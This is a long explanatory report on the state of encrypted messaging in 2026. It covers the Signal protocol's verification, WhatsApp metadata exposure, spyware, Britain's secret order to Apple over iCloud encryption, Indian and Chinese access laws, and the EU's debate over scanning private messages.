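Cryptographers have found flaws in the protocol. One analysis found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy, two of them present in Signal's main code, and the developers fixed the flaws. The strongest evidence that the protocol is sound came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs about libsignal, the software that implements it. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), by the anoni.net community, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and five people completed the work in four weeks. As a test,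 the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. They found no new flaws in the parts they verified.

The proofs hold even against an attacker who controls the network and the servers. They cover one-to-one chats between people with one device each, but not group chats, key generation, or leaks through a chip's power use or timing. They also assume that Alice already has Bob's real identity key, though a dishonest server could give her a fake one.

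### Who has it in 2026

WhatsApp, by far the largest deployment, has encrypted messages by default since 2016. GB News' *20 million people ditched WhatsApp, Instagram, and Facebook in just 3 months* reports that it has more than 3 billion monthly users. Meta (2026) said on its second-quarter earnings call that the app had peaked at 30 million messages a second.

Meta began encrypting Messenger's one-to-one chats by default in December 2023, but in May 2026 the EFF was still waiting for the company to deliver the encrypted group chats it had promised. Apple has encrypted iMessage between its own devices since 2011.

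Until recently, texts between iPhones and Android phones usually travelled as SMS, which phone companies can read. Its replacement, Rich Communication Services (RCS), gained end-to-end encryption across the two systems in May 2026, a change the EFF welcomed (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). But RCS depends on phone companies as well as Apple and Google, so it arrives country by country. In Australia, Telstra began offering RCS only on 16 November 2026, first to Android phones, with iPhones to follow after an Apple update in December (Telecompaper, *Telstra begins RCS messaging rollout across Australian network*). In September, an Android news site was still explaining to readers how to get encrypted RCS (Kellen, 2026, *How to Encrypt RCS Messages Between Android and iPhone*).

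| Service | Users | End-to-end encryption by default |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | More than 3 billion a month | Yes |
| iMessage | Apple publishes no figure; it had 2.35 billion active devices of all kinds in January 2025 | Yes, between Apple devices |
| Messenger | 1.3 billion a month in 2017 | Yes for one-to-one chats, no for groups |
| RCS | More than 1 billion a month in Google's app in 2023 | Yes between Android phones using Google's app; between Android and iPhone it depends on software and carriers |
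| Signal | No official figure | Yes |
| Instagram | 2 billion a day, for the whole app | No |

Signal seems likely to have tens of millions of users, which would make it one or two per cent of WhatsApp's size, but published figures vary widely. Backlinko's *Signal User Statistics* repeats a figure of up to 100 million monthly users, with no visible source. AppGoblin's *Signal Private Messenger*, an automated estimate, gives 4.4 million on Android. That looks too low, because the same page counts 2.2 million installations in four weeks, and half of Signal's Android users can hardly be that new.

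A government that can't read an app's messages can block the app. Meta (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia and internet disruptions in Iran had reduced the number of people using its apps each day. Russia also requires phones sold there to come with Max preinstalled, a domestic messenger without end-to-end encryption. The European Union has instead debated having services scan private messages for illegal material.

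### The option that Instagram removed

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that communication would move to private, encrypted services. Meta announced that it would encrypt Instagram's direct messages by default but never did. Instead, some users got an option that they had to turn on for each chat, according to the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), an alliance of more than 500 organisations and other members. Meta said in March 2026 that it would withdraw the option, and did so on 8 May.

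The company said that "very few people were opting in" and pointed anyone who wanted encryption to WhatsApp. Critics replied that hardly anybody could have opted in. The EFF counted four steps to switch the feature on and said few people knew it existed. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) includes a screenshot of the settings of an account in Spain, where the option was missing. Sifaoui (2026) argued in *Built to fail* that such a design can be expected to produce low use, which therefore reveals little about demand.

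That seems right, because Meta's statement doesn't distinguish people who didn't want encryption from those who had never heard of it or couldn't get it. The same pattern had already appeared in email at the university where senders encrypted 0.06% of their messages.

Meta may have had other reasons. The coalition concedes that running both encrypted and unencrypted systems is expensive, and that engineers must rebuild features such as media sharing to work with encryption. But Meta said in 2023 that it had overcome the technical obstacles, according to *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable* (Lovejoy, 2026). Child safety is a more serious concern. According to internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, Meta projected that default encryption could cut its reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material by around 65%. Sifaoui takes this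 trade-off seriously but argues that a company's ability to see a message does not by itself stop the harm.

The child safety argument doesn't fit well with the argument from low use. If almost nobody had switched encryption on, removing it gave Meta's moderators little new to see. Sifaoui's suggestion that Meta wanted the content for advertising, or to comply with a new American law on intimate images, has the same problem. Meta mainly gave up the prospect of encryption by default for an app with 2 billion daily users. According to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*, Meta can now read text, pictures, videos and voice notes in all of Instagram's direct messages.

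Opt-in encryption has another drawback, which the dispute mostly overlooked. When few people use an option, using it draws attention, and a company's records of who switched it on can be read as a list of people with something to hide. On WhatsApp, everyone's messages are encrypted, so sending an encrypted message doesn't suggest that the sender is being cautious. Removing encryption from WhatsApp would also cause an outcry, whereas Meta removed it from Instagram with only a statement from a spokesperson.

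### Three and a half billion phone numbers

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, but it knows who its users are, and until October 2025 almost anyone else could find out too. When someone installs the app and shares their address book, WhatsApp's servers report which numbers in it have accounts. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues investigated how many numbers one person could check this way.

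Between December 2024 and April 2025, a team mostly from the University of Vienna checked 63 billion possible mobile numbers in 245 countries and found all 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts. They used a single university server, checked more than 100 million numbers an hour, and made no attempt to hide, but WhatsApp didn't block them. A similar study a few years earlier took 34 days to check 50.5 million numbers.

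They read no messages. For each account they could collect the public encryption keys, some timestamps, a list of linked devices, and the profile picture and "about" text if the owner let everyone see them. This was enough to estimate how many people use WhatsApp in each country, on what kind of phone and how actively. It also exposed individual accounts in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where the authorities ban WhatsApp and having an account can be dangerous. Such data stays useful for years. About half of the phone numbers in a collection scraped from Facebook, which became public in 2021, still had active WhatsApp accounts.

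Meta was slow to react. The researchers first reported missing limits on queries in September 2024, and a third report, in April 2025, was marked "not applicable". Meta began working with them only at the end of August 2025, days before they planned to publish, but then moved quickly. WhatsApp now caps how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account, and it uses machine learning to spot scrapers. By early October the researchers had confirmed that the countermeasures worked, and they deleted their data before publishing.

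WhatsApp responded that the study had compiled basic information that people had made visible to "everyone", and that their messages stayed secure. The messages did stay secure. The claim about visibility is true of profile pictures, but nobody had chosen to publish the fact that they had an account. Someone less scrupulous may also have already collected the same list, since the only known attempt met no resistance.

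### What each service can hand over

Signal tries to hold as little user data as possible, a claim that can be checked against its answers to legal demands. In October 2026 American prosecutors demanded all account information for four phone numbers. The anoni.net community reports that only one had an account, and that Signal supplied the time the owner created it and the date it last connected. An earlier demand concerned 37 accounts, and Signal had data on six. Signal does not hold users' contact lists, group memberships or profile names in readable form. It does have their phone numbers, although that is changing. In September 2026 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal introduces registration without a phone number* announced that people testing the Android version could sign up without one.

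The best public comparison with other services is an internal FBI chart from January 2021, obtained by the transparency group Property of the People. Companies may have changed their practices since. According to the chart, investigators with a search warrant can get a WhatsApp user's address book and a list of the other users who have that person in theirs. Under a different kind of court order, WhatsApp could also send them the source and destination of each message, every 15 minutes. WhatsApp says it doesn't normally keep logs of delivered messages, so this covers only messages sent from the day the order takes effect.

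Those records can help convict someone. In 2018 the FBI suspected Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official, of leaking confidential bank reports to a journalist. Within about six hours of starting to collect records from Edwards's phone, agents saw it exchange some 70 messages with the journalist's phone during a roughly 20-minute period after midnight. *ProPublica* later reported that the app was WhatsApp. The complaint used the timing of the messages, but not their content, as part of the case. Edwards pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six months in prison.

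According to its published guidelines for police, Apple keeps records of iMessage lookups for up to 25 days. A lookup occurs when a device checks whether a number can receive iMessages, so it suggests contact but doesn't prove it. Meta's guidelines for Messenger mention message headers and internet addresses. Neither company can decrypt messages in transit, though they may be able to read messages stored in cloud backups.

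Apple and Google also learn something about people's use of other companies' messaging apps, because new-message notifications pass through their servers. In December 2023, US senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments had been demanding records of these notifications. Apple confirmed this and said the US government had previously barred it from telling anyone.

### Spyware, or reading over the user's shoulder

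Several companies sell governments software that takes over a phone remotely and copies messages as the owner reads them.

The best-documented case is a lawsuit that WhatsApp brought against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Over about two weeks in spring 2019, NSO's product targeted some 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature that worked even if the owner didn't answer the call. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that helped investigate, identified more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. NSO says it sells only to governments, for fighting crime and terrorism. A federal judge found the company liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting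 WhatsApp again.

WhatsApp had about 1.5 billion users at the time, so the attack reached roughly one in a million. The true number of spyware victims is higher, because the 1,400 figure covers only one company's product, delivered by one route over a short period. But the price of spyware limits how many people are targeted. According to testimony at the trial, NSO's standard charge to European customers between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for 15 phones at a time, or about $470,000 for each. Customers could switch to new targets, which lowered the cost per victim, but it was still far higher than the cost per person of copying traffic from a cable.

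### Where AI changes the balance

Encryption still prevents agencies from reading messages in bulk. An agency that copied WhatsApp's traffic at its peak would collect 30 million messages a second but couldn't summarise any of them.

AI helps more with metadata, though perhaps less than people assume, because logs of who contacted whom were already easy to search. In the Edwards case, agents began with a suspect and then looked at one phone. AI has made it easier to find out who owns an unfamiliar number, compare the times of contact with travel records and published articles, and do this for every employee with access to a document. This is an inference from what AI does with other scattered data, not a measured result on messaging records.

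The bigger change concerns phones that police have already seized. A phone can hold ten years of conversations in plaintext, which someone used to have to scroll through. In February 2025 Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools police use to copy phones' contents, announced AI features that summarise chat logs and audio. An officer who once would have read the past week of messages can now get a digest of everything, even in a minor case. The digest also covers everyone who ever wrote to the phone's owner, however careful they were with their own devices.

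Spyware operators must pay to get into a phone and to analyze what they collect. AI makes the analysis cheaper, but getting in is still the main constraint. Whether getting in stays expensive depends on whether software that finds security flaws helps the companies that exploit them more than the companies that repair them. AI assistants that read messages inside the app add another place where the plaintext exists.

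Deleting old messages is the easiest defence against a search of the phone. Signal and WhatsApp both offer a timer that erases messages from everyone's phones after a set period, so the history disappears along with the keys. The timer doesn't remove screenshots or stop spyware from copying messages as they arrive. Both apps leave it off by default.

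## Apple's encrypted iCloud storage and the British government's secret order

A phone's message history is often also stored in the owner's online backup. Many iPhones back up every night to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and who can read that backup depends on a setting that most owners have probably never looked at.

### Who holds the keys

Under the default setting, standard data protection, an iPhone encrypts most data before uploading it, but also uploads the keys. According to Apple's *iCloud security overview*, the keys are stored in hardware security modules, specialised machines in Apple's data centres that protect keys. Apple can therefore recover the data of a customer who forgets a password, and can also decrypt data for police who bring a warrant. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an option that Apple introduced in the United States in December 2022 and elsewhere soon afterwards,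 leaves the keys to most of the data on the user's devices, so Apple can no longer recover that data or decrypt it for police.

Standard protection already gives 15 categories of data end-to-end encryption, and ADP raises the number to 25, according to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*.

| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys by default | Who holds them with ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |
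| Device backups, photos, files, notes, reminders, voice memos | Apple | The user's devices |
| Passwords, health data, payment details, Safari history | The user's devices | The user's devices |
| Messages | The user's devices, but Apple too if iCloud Backup is on | The user's devices |

A default iCloud backup contains a copy of the key to the user's messages, and Apple holds the key to the backup. Advanced Data Protection (ADP) fixes this only for the person who turns it on. If Alice uses ADP and Bob doesn't, Apple may still be able to read their conversation from Bob's backup.

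Even with ADP, Apple keeps the keys to some metadata, including when the user last opened a file, how often they have viewed a photo, and which apps a backup contains. It also keeps checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so that it doesn't store the same file twice. A checksum can show that an account contains an exact copy of a known photo, but it can't show what an unknown photo looks like.

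Apple has not published how many people use ADP, but the share is probably small because users have to find the option, update every device on the account, and set up a recovery contact or recovery key. Many people are more likely to lose a password than to be investigated, so leaving the keys with Apple is reasonable for them. Police had an interest in that default long before ADP existed. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had dropped an earlier plan for end-to-end encrypted backups after the FBI complained, though it couldn't establish that the complaint was the reason.

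### The notice and the withdrawal

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a communications company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The notice does not itself authorise access to anyone's data. The Home Secretary must consider it necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The power extends to companies abroad. A company that receives a notice may not reveal it without the Home Secretary's permission.

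On 7 February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a secret order from the British government in January. The order reportedly required a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. Apple announced on 24 February that it was withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP) from Britain, according to the timeline in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Apple added that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

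New British users lost the option, but those who already had ADP kept it. Apple told them that they would eventually have to switch it off to keep using iCloud, but it had still set no deadline in late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community. Alexander Cohen, who writes about Apple, explained in a comment on Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026) that Apple's servers can't switch ADP off for existing users because only a user's own trusted devices can change the setting.

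American officials quickly objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February that a backdoor to Americans' data would violate their privacy and create a weakness for adversaries to exploit. President Trump told *The Spectator* that it was something "you hear about with China". Britain risked losing an agreement, in force since 2022, that lets its agencies send warrants directly to American companies, provided they don't target people in the United States.

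In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official who expected the Home Office to back down, and on 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But on 1 October the newspaper reported that the government had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. Privacy International points out that the public does not know whether this means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

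### Two sets of claims

Apple challenged the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the judges to keep the claim secret and to leave the hearing off the public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and refused the request. They named the parties on 7 April 2025 but did not confirm that a notice existed.

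Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals had filed their own claim on 13 March 2025. The tribunal wanted to hear as much as possible in public, so it ordered the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, which would let lawyers argue about a notice that nobody had officially confirmed. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that the tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to join. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 because of a "change in circumstances", shortly after the reports of a second notice. The campaigners' claim continued, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

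At that point the Home Office was still refusing to confirm anything. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator had accepted the department's refusal to answer a freedom of information request about the notice, and a minister had declined to answer an MP's question on the subject.

The tribunal rejected that secrecy on 19 November 2026, when it published a ruling confirming that Apple had received a notice of this kind (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal's rules prohibit any disclosure that would damage national security, whatever the public interest in openness, so the judges had to find that the government had not shown such damage. Courts usually defer to ministers on that question, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) describes several gaps in the government's evidence. The Home Office said that its leak inquiries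 had identified no government source for the newspaper stories, but gave no details of the inquiries. It also offered no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm.

The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior American officials. The judges noted that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot, according to Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

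The ruling is narrow. The judges left the question of lawfulness for the full hearing and kept secret what the notice requires and whom it covers. They agreed that releasing all of that material would damage national security, and the tribunal will decide later which details can be released. It can hear two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. These are whether the power reaches interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The campaigners' hearing had been due in December 2026, but all sides agreed this was impractical. They expect to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

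### The case for lawful access

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson's response to the ruling. The spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different. Apple had helped the police for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson also argued that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not company boardrooms.

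The claim that the orders maintain an existing ability is largely fair. Before ADP, Apple held the keys to every iCloud backup, and a company that redesigns its product so that no warrant can work changes the balance between privacy and state access without asking voters. The claim fits the second order, which was aimed at British users, much better than the first, which reportedly covered people with no connection to Britain. The word "maintain" also understates the demand, since Apple would have to take back keys it had deliberately given up.

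A house search is a fair comparison for the warrant, which concerns one suspect, but not for the notice, because the withdrawal of ADP affected every British customer who might have wanted it. Searching an iCloud account also differs in scale from searching a house, since the account, like a seized phone, can hold a decade of messages that software can now summarise.

Parliament passed the 2016 act, which supports the argument from democracy. But voters can't judge a use of the power that ministers won't admit to, and ministers refused to acknowledge this order for 21 months after the first report. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer whom Martin quotes, argued that an order that could take encryption away from millions of people differs from a live operation and doesn't deserve the same secrecy.

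It is harder to judge whether the notice helps catch many criminals, and the spokesperson gave no figure for investigations that ADP had blocked. In 2018 two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that access existed. That seems plausible for a service with strong encryption by default, since criminals, like most people, tend to keep default settings. The argument is less convincing for ADP, because only people willing to search the settings and store a recovery key would have had it, and they seem the most likely to switch to another product.

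### A capability built for one state

Opponents reply that a company can't build access for one government only. Privacy International argues that weakening encryption for anyone creates weaknesses that hostile actors will exploit. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen security researchers including Harold Abelson and Ross Anderson, argues that access systems add complexity, which leads to bugs, and concentrate valuable keys in places that attackers will target.

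Outsiders have exploited wiretapping systems before. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

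The argument is strong against a secret way into ADP, which the first notice reportedly demanded, but weaker against removing the feature, which appears to be how Apple complied. Removing ADP in Britain didn't weaken it for anyone in France or Canada. British users were left with the protection that most iCloud customers have everywhere. They are worse off if someone breaks into Apple's data centres or steals its keys, but there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen those keys.

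Levy and Robinson suggested a way around the technical objection, in which a messaging service would silently add an investigator to an encrypted chat without changing the cipher. But the service would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and the screens and public logs that let people check each other's keys are meant to expose that deception. They also conceded that the details of any access scheme would probably become public.

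The other version of the reply is political, and Apple did not resolve it by withdrawing ADP. If Britain can make Apple keep the keys to British residents' data, other governments can ask for the same, and several already have laws that would let them.

### India and China

The European Union's plan to scan private messages would require services to look for illegal content. Rule 4(2) of India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries instead requires services to identify who first sent a message that investigators already have. The Indian rule falls between the British and Chinese laws in some respects.

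| | Britain, section 253 | India, rule 4(2) | China, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Communications companies, including foreign ones | Messaging services with at least 5 million registered users in India | Telecoms and internet companies |
| What they must do | Stay able to carry out warrants, which can mean removing their own encryption | Identify the first sender of a message | Provide technical interfaces, decryption and other help |
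| For what purpose | Any warrant the act covers, including for serious crime | State security, public order and serious sexual offences | Preventing and investigating terrorism |
| Who approves | The Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner | A court or a senior official | No approval procedure in the article |

Authorities may not use the Indian rule where a less intrusive method would work, or to make a company disclose a message's contents. On paper, that leaves end-to-end encryption intact. But nobody knows in advance which message a court will ask about, so a service would have to record or label every message, including those of people who aren't suspected of anything.

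Tracing a message may also identify the wrong originator, because someone who copies a text by hand or takes a screenshot starts a new chain. If a message came from abroad, the rule treats the first person in India to send it as its originator, even if that person only forwarded it. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, and in April 2024 its lawyer told the judges that the app would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

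Article 18 of China's Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since January 2016, requires companies to give the police and state security bodies technical interfaces, decryption and other support when those bodies lawfully prevent or investigate terrorism. An earlier draft also required companies to submit encryption schemes for review and keep users' data in China, but the legislature removed both requirements after foreign governments and companies objected. The article does not require demands for support to be proportionate or independently approved. A company that refuses faces a fine, and in serious cases the police can detain the staff responsible for up to 15 days.

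Trump's comparison of Britain with China therefore holds for what the two governments can demand, but not for how a company can resist. Britain's power is broader on paper because it isn't confined to terrorism, although China's definition of terrorism covers advocacy as well as acts. But Apple has been able to sue the Home Secretary twice and win in public on secrecy. Apple said in 2018 that it had argued unsuccessfully against China's cloud storage laws. That year it moved the encryption keys for Chinese accounts into China, where a local company, GCBD, now runs iCloud.

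Apple's support pages don't make clear whether customers of GCBD's service can turn on ADP. Its Hong Kong pages give the usual instructions, so new iPhone owners there can apparently use the stronger encryption, which is unavailable to new owners in London.

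## The European Union's plan to scan private messages

The British notice went to one company, but the European Union has been negotiating since 2022 over a law that would cover every messaging service its residents use. In May of that year the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. Under the draft, authorities could have ordered a service to search its users' messages for sexual images of children and for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The orders could also have applied to end-to-end encrypted services, which would have needed client-side scanning to check messages on users' own phones.

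The draft becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. They had not agreed on one by early December 2026.

### Optional scanning of everyone, or compulsory scanning of suspects

Some companies scanned private messages long before the Commission's draft. In December 2020 a new definition in EU telecoms law brought webmail and chat apps under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, so the companies lost their legal basis for scanning. A temporary exemption restored it in 2021. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

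The Parliament settled its position on the permanent law in 2023, accepting compulsory scanning only of particular suspects and only on a judge's order. The governments took two years longer. In July 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed another text with compulsory orders, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material*. On 26 November 2025 the governments dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making the voluntary exemption permanent. Paulic reported in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner in charge, told members of the Parliament (MEPs) he was disappointed and preferred their version.

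| | Is scanning compulsory? | Whose messages? | What does it look for? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 2022 | Yes, on an order | Potentially every user of the service | Known images, new images, grooming | Included |
| Parliament's demands, late 2026 | Yes, on a judge's order | Specific suspects | Known images | Excluded |
| Council's position, November 2025 | No | Any user, if the company chooses | Known images, new images, grooming | Encryption must not be weakened |
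| Interim rules, July 2026 | No | Any user, if the company chooses | Known images, new images, grooming | Excluded |

The temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026. Talks on extending it had failed in March because MEPs insisted on changing its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Alexandersson, a Swedish campaigner against the plan, complained in *Chat Control* (2026) that more MEPs voted in July to reject new interim rules than to keep them, by 314 to 276. But rejection at that stage requires a majority of all 720 members, present or not, so the rules survived. The Council adopted them on 23 July, and they are valid until 3 April 2028.

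The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) includes an important limit, added by the Parliament, that excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The odd choice of tenses seems deliberate, because it appears to rule out client-side scanning as well. Encryption "will be" applied to a photo that a phone scans before sending, and "has been" applied to one that it scans on arrival. France voted for the rules but objected that this wording was "very broad", in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

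By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep encrypted content out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026). They still disagreed about how far scanning of unencrypted messages should go. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November recorded that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. The Parliament's negotiators refused to change their position, and Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, was considering bypassing them and approaching the leaders of the party groups, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

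Another document leaked on 1 December. According to the German Bar Association, it showed Ireland proposing to delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors discussed the negotiations on 2 December, but Reuter, writing that afternoon, did not report a result. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission are due to meet next on 8 December, and negotiators hope to finish then. If they fail, the interim rules stay in force until April 2028.

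### Known images, new images and grooming

The three things that companies look for need different software, and the software makes very different numbers of mistakes.

Matching known images is the most reliable method. A child-protection organisation keeps a list of hashes, which are short strings of numbers computed from pictures that its analysts have confirmed as abuse. The messaging service computes the hash of every image its users send and compares it with the list. Unlike Apple's iCloud checksums, which find only exact copies, scanning tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use perceptual hashes, which barely change when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. An innocent photo triggers an alert only if its hash happens to be very close to one on the list. Matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet.

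Detecting new images requires a classifier, an AI model trained on labelled examples. It gives each picture a score, and the company decides how high a score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. A classifier makes more mistakes than matching because it has to judge what a picture shows. That can be hard even for a person when the photo is of a child in the bath, or of a 19-year-old who looks 15. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Google has people check what its classifier flags, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

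Grooming is the hardest to detect, since every message in a conversation may be legal. The software looks for patterns such as a large age difference or requests for secrecy or a photo. Messages from relatives, teachers and teenage couples show some of the same patterns.

In 2022, the Commission published accuracy figures for all three in the assessment that accompanied its draft. All the figures came from the tools' makers or from tests on selected data.

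| What the software looks for | Tool | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | PhotoDNA | At most 1 false match in 50 billion |
| New images | A classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit | 99.9% of flagged images showed abuse; the tool found 80% of the abuse images |
| Grooming | A Microsoft tool | 88% of flagged conversations held up when people reviewed them |

Microsoft later advised against relying on the 88% figure in debates about policy for the EU, which has 24 official languages, because the figure applied to a single English-language technique trained on a small set of old conversations.

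These figures also cover only technical errors, and a correct match can still be useless to the police. In 2024, Germany's federal police received about 205,000 reports from the American clearing house for child abuse material and found that nearly half concerned nothing criminal under German law. Facebook studied 150 accounts it had reported and estimated that more than three-quarters of the owners had no malicious intent. They had shared an image out of outrage, for example, or as a tasteless joke.

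### A billion messages a day

Thorn's 99.9% figure does not necessarily mean that its tool is almost never wrong, because that depends on how rare abuse is among the messages it scans. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real service.

Suppose a service carries 1 billion messages a day and 1 in 1 million is criminal. That makes 1,000 criminal messages and 999,999,000 innocent ones. A classifier catches 90% of the criminal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

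- True alerts: 90% of 1,000 = 900.
- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,999,000 = 999,999, or about 1 million.

Only about 1 alert in 1,100 is correct. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the service needs roughly 1,040 people working eight-hour days to review one day's alerts, nearly all of which are for innocent private messages. For half of the alerts to be correct, the classifier would have to cut its false alerts by a factor of 1,100, to about 1 in every million innocent messages.

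The 0.1% error rate is a fair guess. Suppose that half the images in Thorn's test showed abuse. For every 100 abuse images, the tool would correctly flag 80. At 99.9% precision, it would also wrongly flag about 0.08 of the 100 innocent images, an error rate of 0.08%. The tool's flags would be correct 99.9% of the time in the test but almost never in the example, because so few of the example's messages are criminal.

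Matching avoids the problem. If every one of the billion messages contained a picture, PhotoDNA's published rate would produce about one false match every 50 days.

A company can do better than the example by scanning only images, or only accounts it already has reason to suspect, or by waiting for several alerts on the same account. Waiting helps against random errors, but it helps less when a parent sends the grandparents an album of beach photos, because the classifier is likely to make the same mistake on many of them. Requiring suspicion before scanning, as the Parliament demands, also makes a larger share of alerts correct. If 1 in 100 of the suspects' messages were criminal, about nine in ten of the same classifier's alerts would be right.

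The interim rules address part of this. A company may not report a new image or a suspected case of grooming until a person has confirmed it. This protects innocent users from being wrongly reported to the police, but a reviewer still sees their messages. Software that scans text must also be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect suspicious patterns. Older grooming detectors fit that condition. Large language models would probably make fewer mistakes because they can follow what a conversation is about, but that ability also makes it hard to see how a company could use one within the rules.

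### Scanning on the phone

So far, companies have scanned messages on their own servers, where they can already read them. Client-side scanning runs on the phone, so it also works for encrypted apps. The phone compares each picture with a list of hashes or runs a classifier on it, and sends a report if either method flags the picture. The message is still encrypted in transit.

Alexandersson recalls that Ylva Johansson, the commissioner who proposed the regulation, compared scanning to a sniffer dog that can find drugs without anyone opening the suitcase. The comparison fails for encrypted messages because a scanner can't detect their content from good ciphertext. Client-side scanning instead inspects everyone's messages on their devices before they are encrypted.

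Apple came closest to building such a system. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching software from iPhones and produced pairs of quite different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such pairs. It paused the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

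In October 2021, a month after Apple paused its plan, fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie, Matt Blaze and Bruce Schneier, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which is still the standard case against client-side scanning. Alongside more technical arguments, they called the technique a form of bulk interception that runs on everybody's own device. Unlike a wiretap, which requires a suspect, the software searches people whom nobody suspects of anything.

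- The software doesn't know what it is looking for. A list of hashes works equally well for abuse images, protest posters or leaked documents, and users can't inspect the list, because the hashes are unreadable and the originals are illegal to own. A government could add new targets without changing the app.
- Anyone with a phone has a copy of the scanner. Criminals can test their pictures against it in private and keep altering them until they pass, and a malicious person can make harmless-looking pictures that trigger it and send them to somebody else.
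- Scanning software with access to every message is one more thing for spies and criminals to break into.

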